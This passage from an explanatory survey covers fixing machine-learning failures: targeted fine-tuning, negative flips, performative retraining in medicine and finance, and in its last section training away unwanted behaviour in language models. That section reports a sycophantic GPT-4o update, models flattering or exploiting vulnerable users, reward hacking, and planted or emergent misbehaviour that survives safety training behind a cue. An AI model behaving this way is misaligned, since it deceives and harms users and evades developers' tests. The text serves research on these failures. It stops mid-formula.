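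If a description captures the cause of a model's failures, the model should also fail often on new images that fit the description. ViT-H/14, a large classifier, failed on 28% of new images that fit AdaVision's descriptions but on only 7% to 9% of those that fit Domino's. One of Domino's descriptions was of a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom, and the model failed on just 10% of new images like that. Training on more of them would mostly have added examples that the model already classified correctly.

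### A repair that generalised

Gao and colleagues then used AdaVision's results to repair the classifier. They fine-tuned the model on 600 images, 20 from each of 30 failing topics involving six objects, such as bananas and brooms. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on 600 ordinary images of the same objects.

| Test | Before | After ordinary images | After images from failing topics |
|---|---|---|---|
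| Unseen images of the failing topics | 72.6% | 82.5% | 91.2% |
| Google images of the failing topics | 76.7% | 82.9% | 90.6% |
| 19 control topics | 91.3% | 90.8% | 91.9% |
| ImageNet | 88.4% | 88.5% | 88.4% |
| The six objects in five other test sets | 78.0% | 82.1% | 84.0% |

The researchers used control topics to check for the repair's most likely side effects. The original model often labelled lemons next to tea as consommé, a clear soup. Fine-tuning could have removed this error by making the model less likely to recognise consommé at all, so the researchers also tested the fine-tuned model on pictures of the soup. Likewise, they paired witches riding brooms with witches beside cauldrons.

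The results meet all the requirements the researchers tested. The Google images are useful evidence because they came from a different source than the training images. But training on ordinary images of the six objects produced 9.9 of the 18.6 points gained on unseen images of the failing topics, so about half of the improvement didn't depend on knowing where the model failed. The experiment covered only six objects and one round of repair, and Gao and colleagues warn that smaller models may forget more.

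### Learning a shortcut from the repair

Fine-tuning on failures can teach a new shortcut if the added examples are too alike. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) studied a model that judges whether a review is positive. The model had trouble with slang, such as "the tacos were the bomb". If nearly all the added examples use "bomb" as praise, the model can fit them by treating the word as positive everywhere, including in a report that police found a bomb in the restaurant.

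The researchers tested this on restaurant reviews containing slang words and on sentences that used the same words in their ordinary senses. The original model was 89.1% accurate on the slang reviews and 100% accurate on the ordinary uses. Fine-tuning on 16 reviews raised accuracy on slang to about 93%, but as the researchers added examples, accuracy on the ordinary uses fell substantially and varied widely between runs. A team that tested only on new slang reviews would have seen the improvement generalise but missed this decline.

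Murty and colleagues' alternative was a written correction with a condition, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". They trained the model beforehand to apply such corrections, using artificial examples. Its output is then

new prediction = g × (prediction using the correction) + (1 − g) × (old prediction),

where g is the model's estimate of the probability that the condition holds. For a sentence about the police, g should be close to 0, so the old prediction stands. These corrections raised accuracy on slang to 93.2% and left accuracy on the ordinary uses at 100%. A hand-written rule that replaced slang words with their meanings reached 91.9% on slang but reduced accuracy on the ordinary uses to 88.1%.

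On two other datasets, fine-tuning needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the written corrections. But in a task that involved identifying married couples, six of the seven corrections lowered the F1 score when used alone, although all seven together raised it from 65.5 to 72.9. The model sometimes applied a correction where its condition didn't hold, and it did this less often when a better-fitting correction was available. These results come from T5-large, a small language model by current standards. Newer models may follow written corrections without this special training, but a narrow set of examples can still leave the intended rule unclear.

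### Removing the cases that taught the error

A model may also fail because some of its training examples are wrong or misleading, in which case removing them may work better than adding more. Tanno and colleagues look for such examples by briefly training the model on its failures. They then give each original training example z the score

r(z) = log p(z|old model) − log p(z|model after training on the failures),

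where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's recorded label. A positive score means that learning to handle the failures made this label less probable, so the example conflicts with the repair. The method removes the influence of the examples with the highest scores.

In one experiment, researchers swapped some labels between similar classes, such as the handwritten digits 1 and 7. They used half the model's errors to find harmful training examples and kept the other half for testing. Removing the examples scored as most harmful corrected many of the held-out errors, with little harm to cases the model already got right.

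In another experiment, researchers added random noise to 30% of the training images in some classes. Removing every noisy image barely reduced the errors in those classes, although an engineer looking through the training data would probably have blamed the noise. Removing the images with the highest scores helped more. Many of these were ambiguous pictures from other classes, such as badly written digits.

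### New errors in cases that used to work

Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 cases from users right before fine-tuning. On the same cases, the fine-tuned model fixes 50 errors but makes 30 new ones, so accuracy rises from 85% to 87%. The 30 new errors, or negative flips, are 3% of all the cases and 3.5% of those the model used to get right.

The update gains 2 points overall, but 30 users now see an error where they saw none before. The update does more harm than good if each new error is more than 50/30 ≈ 1.7 times as harmful as each repaired one. New errors can be especially harmful when people have learned which cases they can leave to the model and no longer check them.

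Forgetting causes some of these flips. If a team fine-tunes only on failed cases, the loss leaves out the cases the model already handles, so a change that repairs one failure and breaks a hundred other cases still lowers the loss. Adding some of the original training data puts such cases back into the loss. A team can also penalise changes to the parameters, with larger penalties for those that matter most to the old predictions, as Tanno and colleagues do when they train a model on its failures.

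Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pre-training, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, show. Suppose the correct answer is x_1 + x_2 and the model computes

v × (b_1x_1 + b_2x_2).

Pre-training has set b_1 and b_2 to 1, which is ideal. The last layer, v, is new and starts at 0. x_2 happens to be 0 in all the fine-tuning cases.

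If engineers train only the last layer, v becomes 1 and the model is right for every input. If they train all the parameters, b_2 stays at 1 because x_2 is always 0 in the fine-tuning cases, but v and b_1 both change until their product is 1. With very small training steps, v² − b_1² keeps its starting value of −1, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b_1 ≈ 1.27. The model now gets every fine-tuning case right, but it predicts 0.79 instead of 1 when x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, and more training on the same cases would not correct this error.

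Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on satellite images of North America and tested it on images of Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy over six familiar datasets and ten shifted ones.

| What was trained | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| All layers | 85.1% | 59.3% |
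| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The two-stage method works because the last layer is already close to right when the other layers begin to change, so those layers need to change much less. In one experiment, they moved about a twentieth as far as in ordinary fine-tuning. Stopping ordinary fine-tuning early did not have the same effect. Even with the best stopping point, chosen using the shifted data, training all layers reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for training the last layer alone.

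Training all layers did better than training only the last one on the two shifted datasets that closely resembled the familiar data. The danger may also be smaller for a deployed model, which already has a trained last layer, than for the networks Kumar and colleagues tested, which were pre-trained but given a new last layer. Fine-tuning a deployed model on a few hundred failures is more like the second stage of the two-stage method. The risk is probably greatest when a team replaces the last layer, for example to add a new class.

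### Small updates to a large model

Keeping an update small is another way to limit the damage. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) tried this on Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter language model that can carry out multi-step programming tasks. It sometimes repeated a step that had already failed or declared a task finished too early. They trained it on 1,590 successful attempts by a stronger model rather than on the failures themselves. They rewarded it for reproducing the stronger model's actions, such as commands, and penalised it if its reasoning drifted from the original model's.

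The update was so small that about two-thirds of it, measured by its overall size, disappeared when the researchers saved the model. Computers store each parameter with limited precision, and a tiny change often rounds back to the old value. The researchers therefore rounded the parameters at every training step, so that the algorithm could adjust the part of the update that would survive.

The original model scored 63.3% in the researchers' own tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. It scored 63.5% after training without the rounding step and 69.1% after the same training with it.

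Both updates made the model less likely to repeat failed steps. On 58 tasks that at least one of the three versions had failed, the original repeated a step in 45% of its attempts, compared with 38% after the ordinary update and 37% after the one with rounding. But the ordinary update barely changed the number of completed tasks, so a team that measured only repeated steps would have thought that both updates had worked.

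Side effects were limited. On six tests of general abilities, neither of the two released versions lost more than 0.8 points. On a separate set of tests, the version stored at lower precision gained 10.9 points in coding but lost 3.1 in research tasks.

The gain on Terminal-Bench may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose which of four training stages to release by comparing them on a subset of the same tasks. They chose the lower-precision version without looking at its scores, and it gained only 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench. But its storage format also prevented some parameters from changing, so the smaller gain doesn't show how much the selection mattered.

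### When a better model makes the system worse

Many systems pass one model's output to another, and fixing the first model can make the second perform worse. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) calls this a self-defeating improvement if the second model still performs worse after being retrained.

In one experiment, researchers studied a system of the kind a self-driving car might use. One model compares images from two cameras to estimate how far away each point is, and other models use these estimates to detect cars and pedestrians. They trained the first model with a different loss function, which reduced its average error from 1.28 to 1.21, and then retrained the detectors. With one type of detector, average precision (higher is better) nevertheless fell from 39.9 to 38.8 for cars and from 34.4 to 27.6 for pedestrians.

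The two drops in accuracy seem to have had different causes. The new loss function made the first model more accurate for points within 20 metres but less accurate for distant ones, and most cars were far away. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, where the estimates had improved. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this apparently made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like.

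To check this explanation, the researchers trained the pedestrian detector only on people within 20 metres. The better distance estimates now raised its average precision from 30.5 to 34.2. This supports their explanation, but 34.2 is still no better than the original system's 34.4. With a second type of detector, the same change did produce a better system, raising average precision from 43.0 to 46.1.

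Wu and colleagues describe other ways such harm can arise. Two models' errors may cancel out, so correcting one model exposes the other's errors. An improved model may also become a near copy of another model in the system, leaving the next model with less information than before. Neither problem shows up in the repaired model's average error, so a team has to test the whole system.

Wang and Machida's *Maintaining Performance of a Machine Learning System Against Imperfect Retraining* compares retraining the first of two models as soon as it falls below standard with waiting until the system's final output does. They assume that retraining the first model while the second is working well breaks the second a quarter of the time. With the values they assume, their equations give acceptable output 74% of the time with prompt retraining and 73% with waiting. Waiting does better only if the chance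 of breaking the second model rises to about two-thirds. None of these values come from a real system, so the result is mainly a reason to measure how often retraining one model breaks another.

### Patching the same weakness repeatedly

A team can retrain a model each time someone finds another failure, but each round may fix only the examples found so far. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, is a clear test of this. Researchers had trained an opponent that beat it by exploiting its poor judgement of stones connected in a ring. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using hand-written positions based on this strategy to start 0.08% of its practice games. As players found other arrangements that worked, the developers added them, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

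In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), researchers trained new opponents against the updated KataGo. One opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo used 65,536 steps of search for each move. A human expert could reproduce the attacks.

The new opponents still used rings of stones, so at least part of the original weakness remained. By May 2024, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training as a version from a year earlier, but it still couldn't reliably judge such positions. The added training therefore fixed, at best, the kinds of ring it had practised on. Only a small share of the practice games included these positions, so more or different training might still work. But the result shows that a team can't confirm a repair by replaying the attack that prompted it, because a new opponent will look for whatever the repair missed.

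Waymo's driverless cars in Austin, Texas, also repeated a known error after an attempted fix. In November 2025, the local school district wrote to the company that its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. At least five of those incidents came after Waymo told the district it had updated its software.

Those five violations show that the update didn't eliminate the problem. It may still have made violations rarer, but checking that would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update. The case is also only indirect evidence about further training, because a software update can change hand-written driving rules as well as trained models.

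## Retraining when the model influences its own data

A model's predictions can change the outcomes that later become its training data. The blood-pressure alarm described earlier prevents the episodes it predicts, so its predictions look wrong in the records. Other predictions make themselves more likely to come true. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to a borrower it considers risky, which makes the borrower more likely to default. They call predictions that influence their own target "performative".

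Police patrols can have a similar effect, because officers record more crime where they patrol more. Suppose each patrol in district A records 11 crimes a year, each patrol in district B records 10, and the police allocate next year's patrols in proportion to recorded crime. If both districts start with the same number of patrols, the ratio of A's patrols to B's grows by 10% a year. After 25 years, A has 92% of the patrols, although it has only slightly more crime. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier mathematical analysis of predictive policing that reached the same conclusion.

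*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats performativity as a distribution shift that deployment causes, so each retrained model causes a new shift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) adds that the effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

### Stable points and optima

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's loss on those cases, which they call its performative risk, is

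PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).

A performative optimum is a model with the lowest possible performative risk (PR). A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged, because it has the lowest loss on the data that its deployment produces.

The stable point and the optimum can be different models. In a simplified version of an example from the paper, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ when the model predicts a probability of 0.5 + θ. The stable point is θ = 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. The optimum is θ = 1/3, where the model predicts 83% and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The exaggerated prediction has a slightly lower squared error because it makes the coin land heads more often, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

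Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss function is suitably curved and the data are not too sensitive to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, the stable points are close to the optima when the model's influence on the data is weak.

### A refit that looks like an improvement

Suppose a model predicts tomorrow's rise in a share price, in per cent, and traders act on the prediction. If the model predicts θ, the outcomes have a mean of 1 + 0.5θ and a standard deviation of 1 + 0.5θ, so a higher prediction makes the price both rise more and vary more. The live loss is the variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the prediction:

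PR(θ) = (1 + 0.5θ)² + (1 + 0.5θ − θ)² = 2 + 0.5θ².

The best prediction is therefore 0, with a loss of 2. Each refit, however, sets the prediction to the mean of the latest outcomes.

| Deployed prediction | Mean and standard deviation of outcomes | Live loss | Prediction after refitting | Refitted model's loss on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
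| 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.13 | 1.75 | 3.06 |
| 2 (the limit) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The first refit seems to halve the loss, from 2 to 1. Once the new model is live, the loss is 2.5, and further refits push it towards 4. Every refit beats the current model on the data in hand, and would also beat it on held-out cases from the same period. The team would see the harm only by measuring the loss after deployment. Even releasing the new model to a few traders first might not reveal it, since so few may not move the price.

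If the standard deviation stayed at 1, the live loss would be 1 + (1 − 0.5θ)². Retraining would produce the same predictions as before, but they would now approach the optimum, and the loss would fall from 2 to 1.25 and on towards 1. Whether retraining helps depends on how the model affects the data, which a team can't work out from one round of data.

The example is a case of a theorem by Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*. If the mean rises by μ and the standard deviation by σ for each unit of θ, then

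excess loss at the stable point = (loss at the optimum) × σ²/(1 − μ)².

Retraining ends with twice the optimal loss when μ = σ = 0.5, and with no excess loss when σ = 0.

Kabra and Patel also prove that retraining never fully settles if every round uses the same number of new cases, because each round's chance error affects the next round's data. With a constant standard deviation of 1, μ = 0.5 and 100 cases a round, the prediction fluctuates around 2 with a typical error of 0.12. With μ = 0.9, the typical error around the stable point is 0.23. A team can reduce these fluctuations by using more cases each round or by adding a growing penalty for moving away from the previous model.

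### When a stable signal exists

The convergence result of Perdomo and colleagues requires the model's influence to be small. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can also converge when the influence is large, provided that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for an input x is

αf\*(x) + βf(x),

where f(x) is the deployed model's prediction, β is the strength of the feedback and f\* is the stable signal. On a video site, for example, the outcome might be how long people watch a video, and the stable signal might be its quality. The site displays videos with high predictions more prominently, so the predictions also affect watch time.

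Each refit minimises the squared error plus a penalty, δf(x)², that discourages large predictions. The next model is then

f_new(x) = [αf\*(x) + βf(x)]/(1 + δ).

If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, the predictions converge to αf\*(x)/(1 + δ − β), which is the stable signal multiplied by a constant.

Suppose video A has a quality of 1 and video B a quality of 2, with α = 1 and β = 2. The first model wrongly predicts 5 minutes for A and 0 for B. Without a penalty, the predictions become 11 and 2, then 23 and 6, and keep growing with A always ahead. With δ = 2, B overtakes A at the fifth refit, and the predictions settle at 1 and 2. People watch for 3 and 6 minutes, because the predictions add to the watch time. Retraining therefore gets the ratio between the videos right but the number of minutes wrong, which in Hardt's terms means it recovers the direction of the signal but not its scale.

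The stable signal may differ from what the site's operators want to measure. For example, if a misleading title attracts viewers wherever the video appears, the signal also includes the title's effect.

Hardt also shows how to use three successive models to estimate the strength of the feedback. In the share-price example, the predictions are 0, 1 and 1.5, so the steps between them are 1 and 0.5. The strength is the ratio of the second step to the first, which is 0.5. This calculation assumes unlimited data and constant feedback. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) points out that the strength is generally unknown in applications and that estimation errors carry over from one round of retraining to the next.

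Language models can influence their own data when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% is fresh human text, Hardt's analysis implies that the gap between the model's next-word probabilities and those of human text shrinks by 10% each round. With no fresh text, the gap doesn't shrink. Both results again assume unlimited data. With limited samples, Hardt notes, repeated training on generated text can degrade a model.

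### How the two results fit together

Hardt's theorem describes where retraining ends up, and Kabra and Patel's describes how good that end point is. The share-price example satisfies both. Its stable signal is 1 and its feedback strength is 0.5, so Hardt's formula without a penalty gives 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, the point that retraining approached. But minimising squared error fits the model only to the average outcome, so retraining does not account for how much the predictions increase the spread of outcomes.

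Hardt uses the penalty to make retraining converge, while Kabra and Patel use it to move the end point closer to the optimum. In the share-price example, a penalty of δ = 1 makes retraining settle at 0.67, with a live loss of 2.22 instead of 4. Only an infinite penalty would bring the prediction to 0. Kabra and Patel acknowledge that choosing the right penalty requires a good estimate of how the model affects the data.

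Hardt's result is therefore more reassuring for a site that only needs to rank videos than for a hospital that treats patients whose risk is above a certain level.

### Scores that predict their own effect

*Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with full treatment. If staff treat patients in proportion to their scores, a stable score for this patient might be 30%. At that score, the patient gets half the full treatment, which lowers the risk to 30%. The score is therefore accurate, but the patient gets too little treatment.

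If a score of 60% would lead to full treatment, the original score of 50% brings the risk down to 17%. A model refitted on such patients gives a score of 17%, so staff treat them less and the risk rises to 39%. The next two refits give scores of 39% and 24%, and the scores gradually converge on 30%. If staff instead give full treatment to everyone who scores above 20% and none to anyone else, the score alternates between 50% and 10% forever. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* that repeated refitting can lead to either pattern. They also show that a better method of fitting can produce a model that performs worse in use, which could persuade a hospital not to adopt it.

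Even the ranking can be wrong if treatment helps some patients more than others. Suppose a second patient has a 40% risk that treatment can't lower. The stable scores are 30% for the first patient and 40% for the second, so the patient who would benefit from treatment ranks below the one who wouldn't. Hardt's guarantee about direction doesn't cover this case because the feedback is stronger for one patient than for the other.

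### Simulations with hospital records

Two groups of researchers have simulated such feedback using real intensive-care records. Adam and colleagues studied cases where a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, but doctors may then give pain relief instead of treatment, and the patient dies. In records of 31,269 patients from a Boston hospital, the researchers changed the outcome to death whenever the model falsely predicted death and the simulated doctor trusted it.

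Without this feedback, a model refitted every year did much better than one trained on the first two years and never updated, but with feedback and full trust, the model that was never updated did better. In another test, the AUROC stayed steady while the share of survivors the model wrongly flagged kept rising, so a team that monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Refitting on only the latest year's data was among the worst strategies, because it discarded older records that the model hadn't affected. A larger original dataset gave some protection. A model trained on 100 patients began with a false-alarm rate of 10% and reached 26.5% after 40 new patients, while one trained on 1,000 was still at 10% after 60.

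This was a worst case, and the rate rose more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, mainly simulated successful treatment, using 130,000 admissions to two hospital systems. In one simulation, a model predicted deaths in intensive care, and its correct alarms prevented 5% of the deaths they predicted. After one round of retraining, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 when its alarms had no effect on patients. At a threshold that caught 90% of deaths, the model raised false alarms for 73% of survivors instead of 56%. Performance stabilised after two or three rounds.

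These losses are surprisingly large for a 5% success rate, and successful treatment may not explain all of them. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients the model correctly classified as safe died of neglect. The altered outcomes stayed in the records during evaluation, so some of the apparent loss may come from counting saved patients as false alarms.

One model can also contaminate the data for another. Vaid and colleagues simulated a model whose alarms helped prevent kidney injury, and therefore some deaths, then trained a new model to predict death. The new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 when 5% of correct kidney alarms prevented the injury, and to 0.54 when half did. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that, in the published version of the study, specificity fell by 9% to 39% of its original value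 after one retraining, and by 8% to 15% for the new model.

### Keeping some data free of the model's influence

Both groups tried removing affected patients from the training data. Adam and colleagues got their best results by dropping every new patient the model had flagged, which worked almost as well as dropping exactly those with false outcomes. But dropping flagged patients also improved the AUROC when there was no feedback, so it may not work as well on other data.

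Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals record whether staff acted on each prediction. When retraining, a team can then exclude the patients whose predictions staff acted on, or give the model this information as an extra input. In their retraining simulation, these corrections did not restore the lost specificity. Excluding those patients also removes many of the sickest patients from the training data, and the models tended to rely too heavily on the extra input.

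Using only untreated patients can also underestimate risk. Suppose 100 patients have the same recorded readings, but half look ill and have a 70% risk without treatment, while the other half have a 30% risk. If staff treat everyone who looks ill, the estimate from untreated patients is 30%, but the average risk without treatment for all 100 is 50%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, warn that monitoring only untreated patients can mislead for similar reasons.

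Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group for whom the hospital doesn't calculate a score. Staff treat these patients according to normal good practice, and the team fits the next model to their outcomes. The paper's main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If doctors give aspirin to women with high scores, a model refitted on those women will underestimate their risk. Data from women in the holdout set wouldn't have this bias, but those women would miss the benefit of the score.

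Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that using a holdout set can still be the more ethical choice, because a biased update would harm everyone who receives a score. The holdout set should be just large enough to train an accurate model. Under their assumptions, the total cost of a well-chosen holdout set grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3) for a population of N, while the cost of a persistently biased score grows in proportion to N. If the population became eight times as large, the cost of the holdout set would therefore grow by a factor of at most about four.

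A model fitted to a holdout set predicts what would happen without the score. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) shows that, in a similar setting, this target stays stable under retraining even though it doesn't minimise the loss on live data. The hospital also has to check the new score against held-out patients, because in the live data, patients whom treatment saves will look like false alarms.

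## Training away unwanted behaviour in large language models

Users' reactions to a language model can become training data for its next version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this helped make an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model in the company's chatbot ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic. OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

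### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with reinforcement learning, scoring each response on signals such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes involving fresher data and the model's memory of users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

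Training signals based on approval can together make a model favour flattery even when no single one would. In an invented example, the main signal gives a frank response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the approval signals give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the approval signals have a total weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the frank response scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.3w, so the frank response scores higher as long as w is below one third. A team that tested two approval signals separately, each with a weight of 0.2, would find that the frank response scored higher both times. With both signals in place, w is 0.4 and the flattering response scores higher.

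OpenAI's standard tests of the new model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The user trial measured approval, much as the new reward signal did, so flattery could raise both scores. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions. The release was complete on a Friday, the problem was clear by Sunday, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on Monday. It later said it would test for sycophancy and treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch.

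Rewarding approval can also teach a model to behave badly towards only some users, so testing it on other users would miss the problem. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small open models to please simulated users, with another language model estimating how satisfied each user would be. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they preferred responses with harmful long-term consequences. One model encouraged a validation-seeking 23-year-old to take up smoking to stay thin, but offered a cautious new parent healthier ways to relieve stress.

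Larger models exploited gameable users less when acting as a life coach (a correlation of −0.84 with model size) but more when giving general advice (0.81). Most standard safety tests didn't predict which models would exploit users. The main exception was a sycophancy test, as models that scored better on it exploited users less when giving general advice (−0.87).

### A disposition or a habit

When training reduces an unwanted behaviour, the model may have become less inclined to it everywhere, or only in situations like those in training. Good results in training are compatible with both. Suppose that

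log-odds of misbehaving = a + b × c,

where c is 1 in chats and 0 when the model works as an agent. At first a = −1.39 and b = 0, so the model misbehaves 20% of the time in both settings. Developers then train it on chats alone until the rate there falls to 0.1%, which requires a + b = −6.91. Every pair of values with that sum fits the training data equally well. Gradient descent changes a and b by equal amounts here, so training ends at a = −4.15 and b = −2.76, and the model still misbehaves in 1.6% of agent tasks. If the chat feature had the value 2 instead of 1, more of the change would go into b, and the rate in agent tasks would be 7.7%.

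In this example, chat training helps in agent tasks, but how much it helps depends on how the model represents the difference between chat and agent tasks. Nobody could work that out from the chat results. As with the pet classifier trained only on daytime photographs, the remedy is to add the missing kind of example to the training data. Training on agent tasks would remove the uncertainty about those tasks, but not about other differences between training and use.

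Safe behaviour may also be harder to carry over to new tasks than skill. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) compared models that imitated a safe teacher with models that imitated a teacher that ignored safety. In one experiment, a small Llama model learned from GPT-5.2 to carry out tasks in customer-records software. The safe teacher also avoided risky actions, such as saving personal information without notifying the user, and warned about problems such as invalid email addresses.

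| Imitation error | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Customer records, safe teacher | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, teacher ignoring safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Simulated drone, teacher avoiding banned zones | 0.6 | 144.7 |
| Simulated drone, teacher ignoring safety | 0.3 | 24.8 |

The proposed explanation is that the safe way to do a task can change sharply when the task changes only a little. For example, a drone can fly straight to a point just in front of a banned zone but has to go round the zone to reach a point just behind it. Slutzky and colleagues measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of the change in the best way of acting to the change in the task. They prove that in some linear control problems this constant can be arbitrarily larger with a safety requirement than without one, but not that it is always larger. They studied only imitation, and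 their language model had just 1 billion parameters, so larger models trained with rewards may do better.

### Misbehaviour that remains behind a cue

Some models behave well in ordinary tests but misbehave when a particular cue is present. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained models to act maliciously in response to such a cue. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in some conditions, though not all, the behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour, their result concerns how hard it is to remove, not how often it arises.

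MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found something similar in models that had learned to reward hack, or exploit flaws in how a task is scored. These models also misbehaved more widely. The researchers then used chat-style prompts to give them standard safety training, which rewards responses that people prefer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misbehaviour fell to zero in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agent tests, so the chat tests alone would have made the training look like a complete fix.

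According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), developers who use such training assume that good behaviour will carry over from training situations to real ones, and that it will persist when the model receives a scaffold, the software that lets it act as an agent. The paper cites a study in which language models usually refused harmful requests but often carried out the same requests once they had a scaffold.

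Dubiński and colleagues tested whether ordinary training on good examples can leave this kind of conditional behaviour. They started from emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may start giving dangerous medical advice. The table shows how often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers after three kinds of training. For the recipes, the cue was a fishing or maritime theme; for the others, it was an instruction to format answers as Python code.

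| Training data | Misaligned answers without the cue | Misaligned answers with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful chats | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 helpful chats | Close to 0% | 0.41% |

The only harmful advice in the recipe model's training data was about food. Yet 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was on a road trip.

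Training on helpful chats after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. With the cue, the remaining rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it. But this was still small and was concentrated in two of the eight questions, so the repair was nearly complete. In the mixed data, the model could fit both kinds of example by making its behaviour depend on the context, so the helpful chats did little to change how it behaved around code.

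Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to the training examples an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem permitted or expected. Researchers hope the model won't behave that way once the instruction is removed. In one experiment, a small set of training examples led GPT-4.1 to identify itself as Hitler in 31% of replies to prompts in a certain format. With inoculation, the rate was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. But when the researchers put the training instruction back into the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100%. In some runs, the persona also returned when the prompt gave the opposite instruction.

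Inoculation seems to work better in realistic training. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it cut misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own responses and reasons before it answers. Dubiński and colleagues tested these two features separately, each time with the training instruction back in the prompt. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own responses instead of another model's, misaligned answers fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time after training on examples with written reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier experiment without reasoning. Most of that drop may have had another cause, because the rate was only 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning from the same examples.

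### New skills and old refusals

Training a model in a new skill can weaken its earlier safety training, even when the new training data contains no harmful examples. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen and Llama models to answer questions using a search engine, and rewarded correct answers. In ordinary tests, the models refused harmful requests about as firmly as before, and Qwen's refusal score was 92.5, compared with 91.8 before the search training. But in a test designed to expose weaknesses, the models' search queries scored up to 69.6% lower on safety than before.

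Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between two kinds of training. Safety training had taught the models to turn a harmful request into a harmless query, while search training rewarded queries that closely matched the request. In ordinary use, the safety training still had the stronger effect.

For a remedy, they identified a direction in the network's internal activity that was associated with harmful queries. They then repeated the search training with the reward

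r = (reward for a correct answer) − λ × p,

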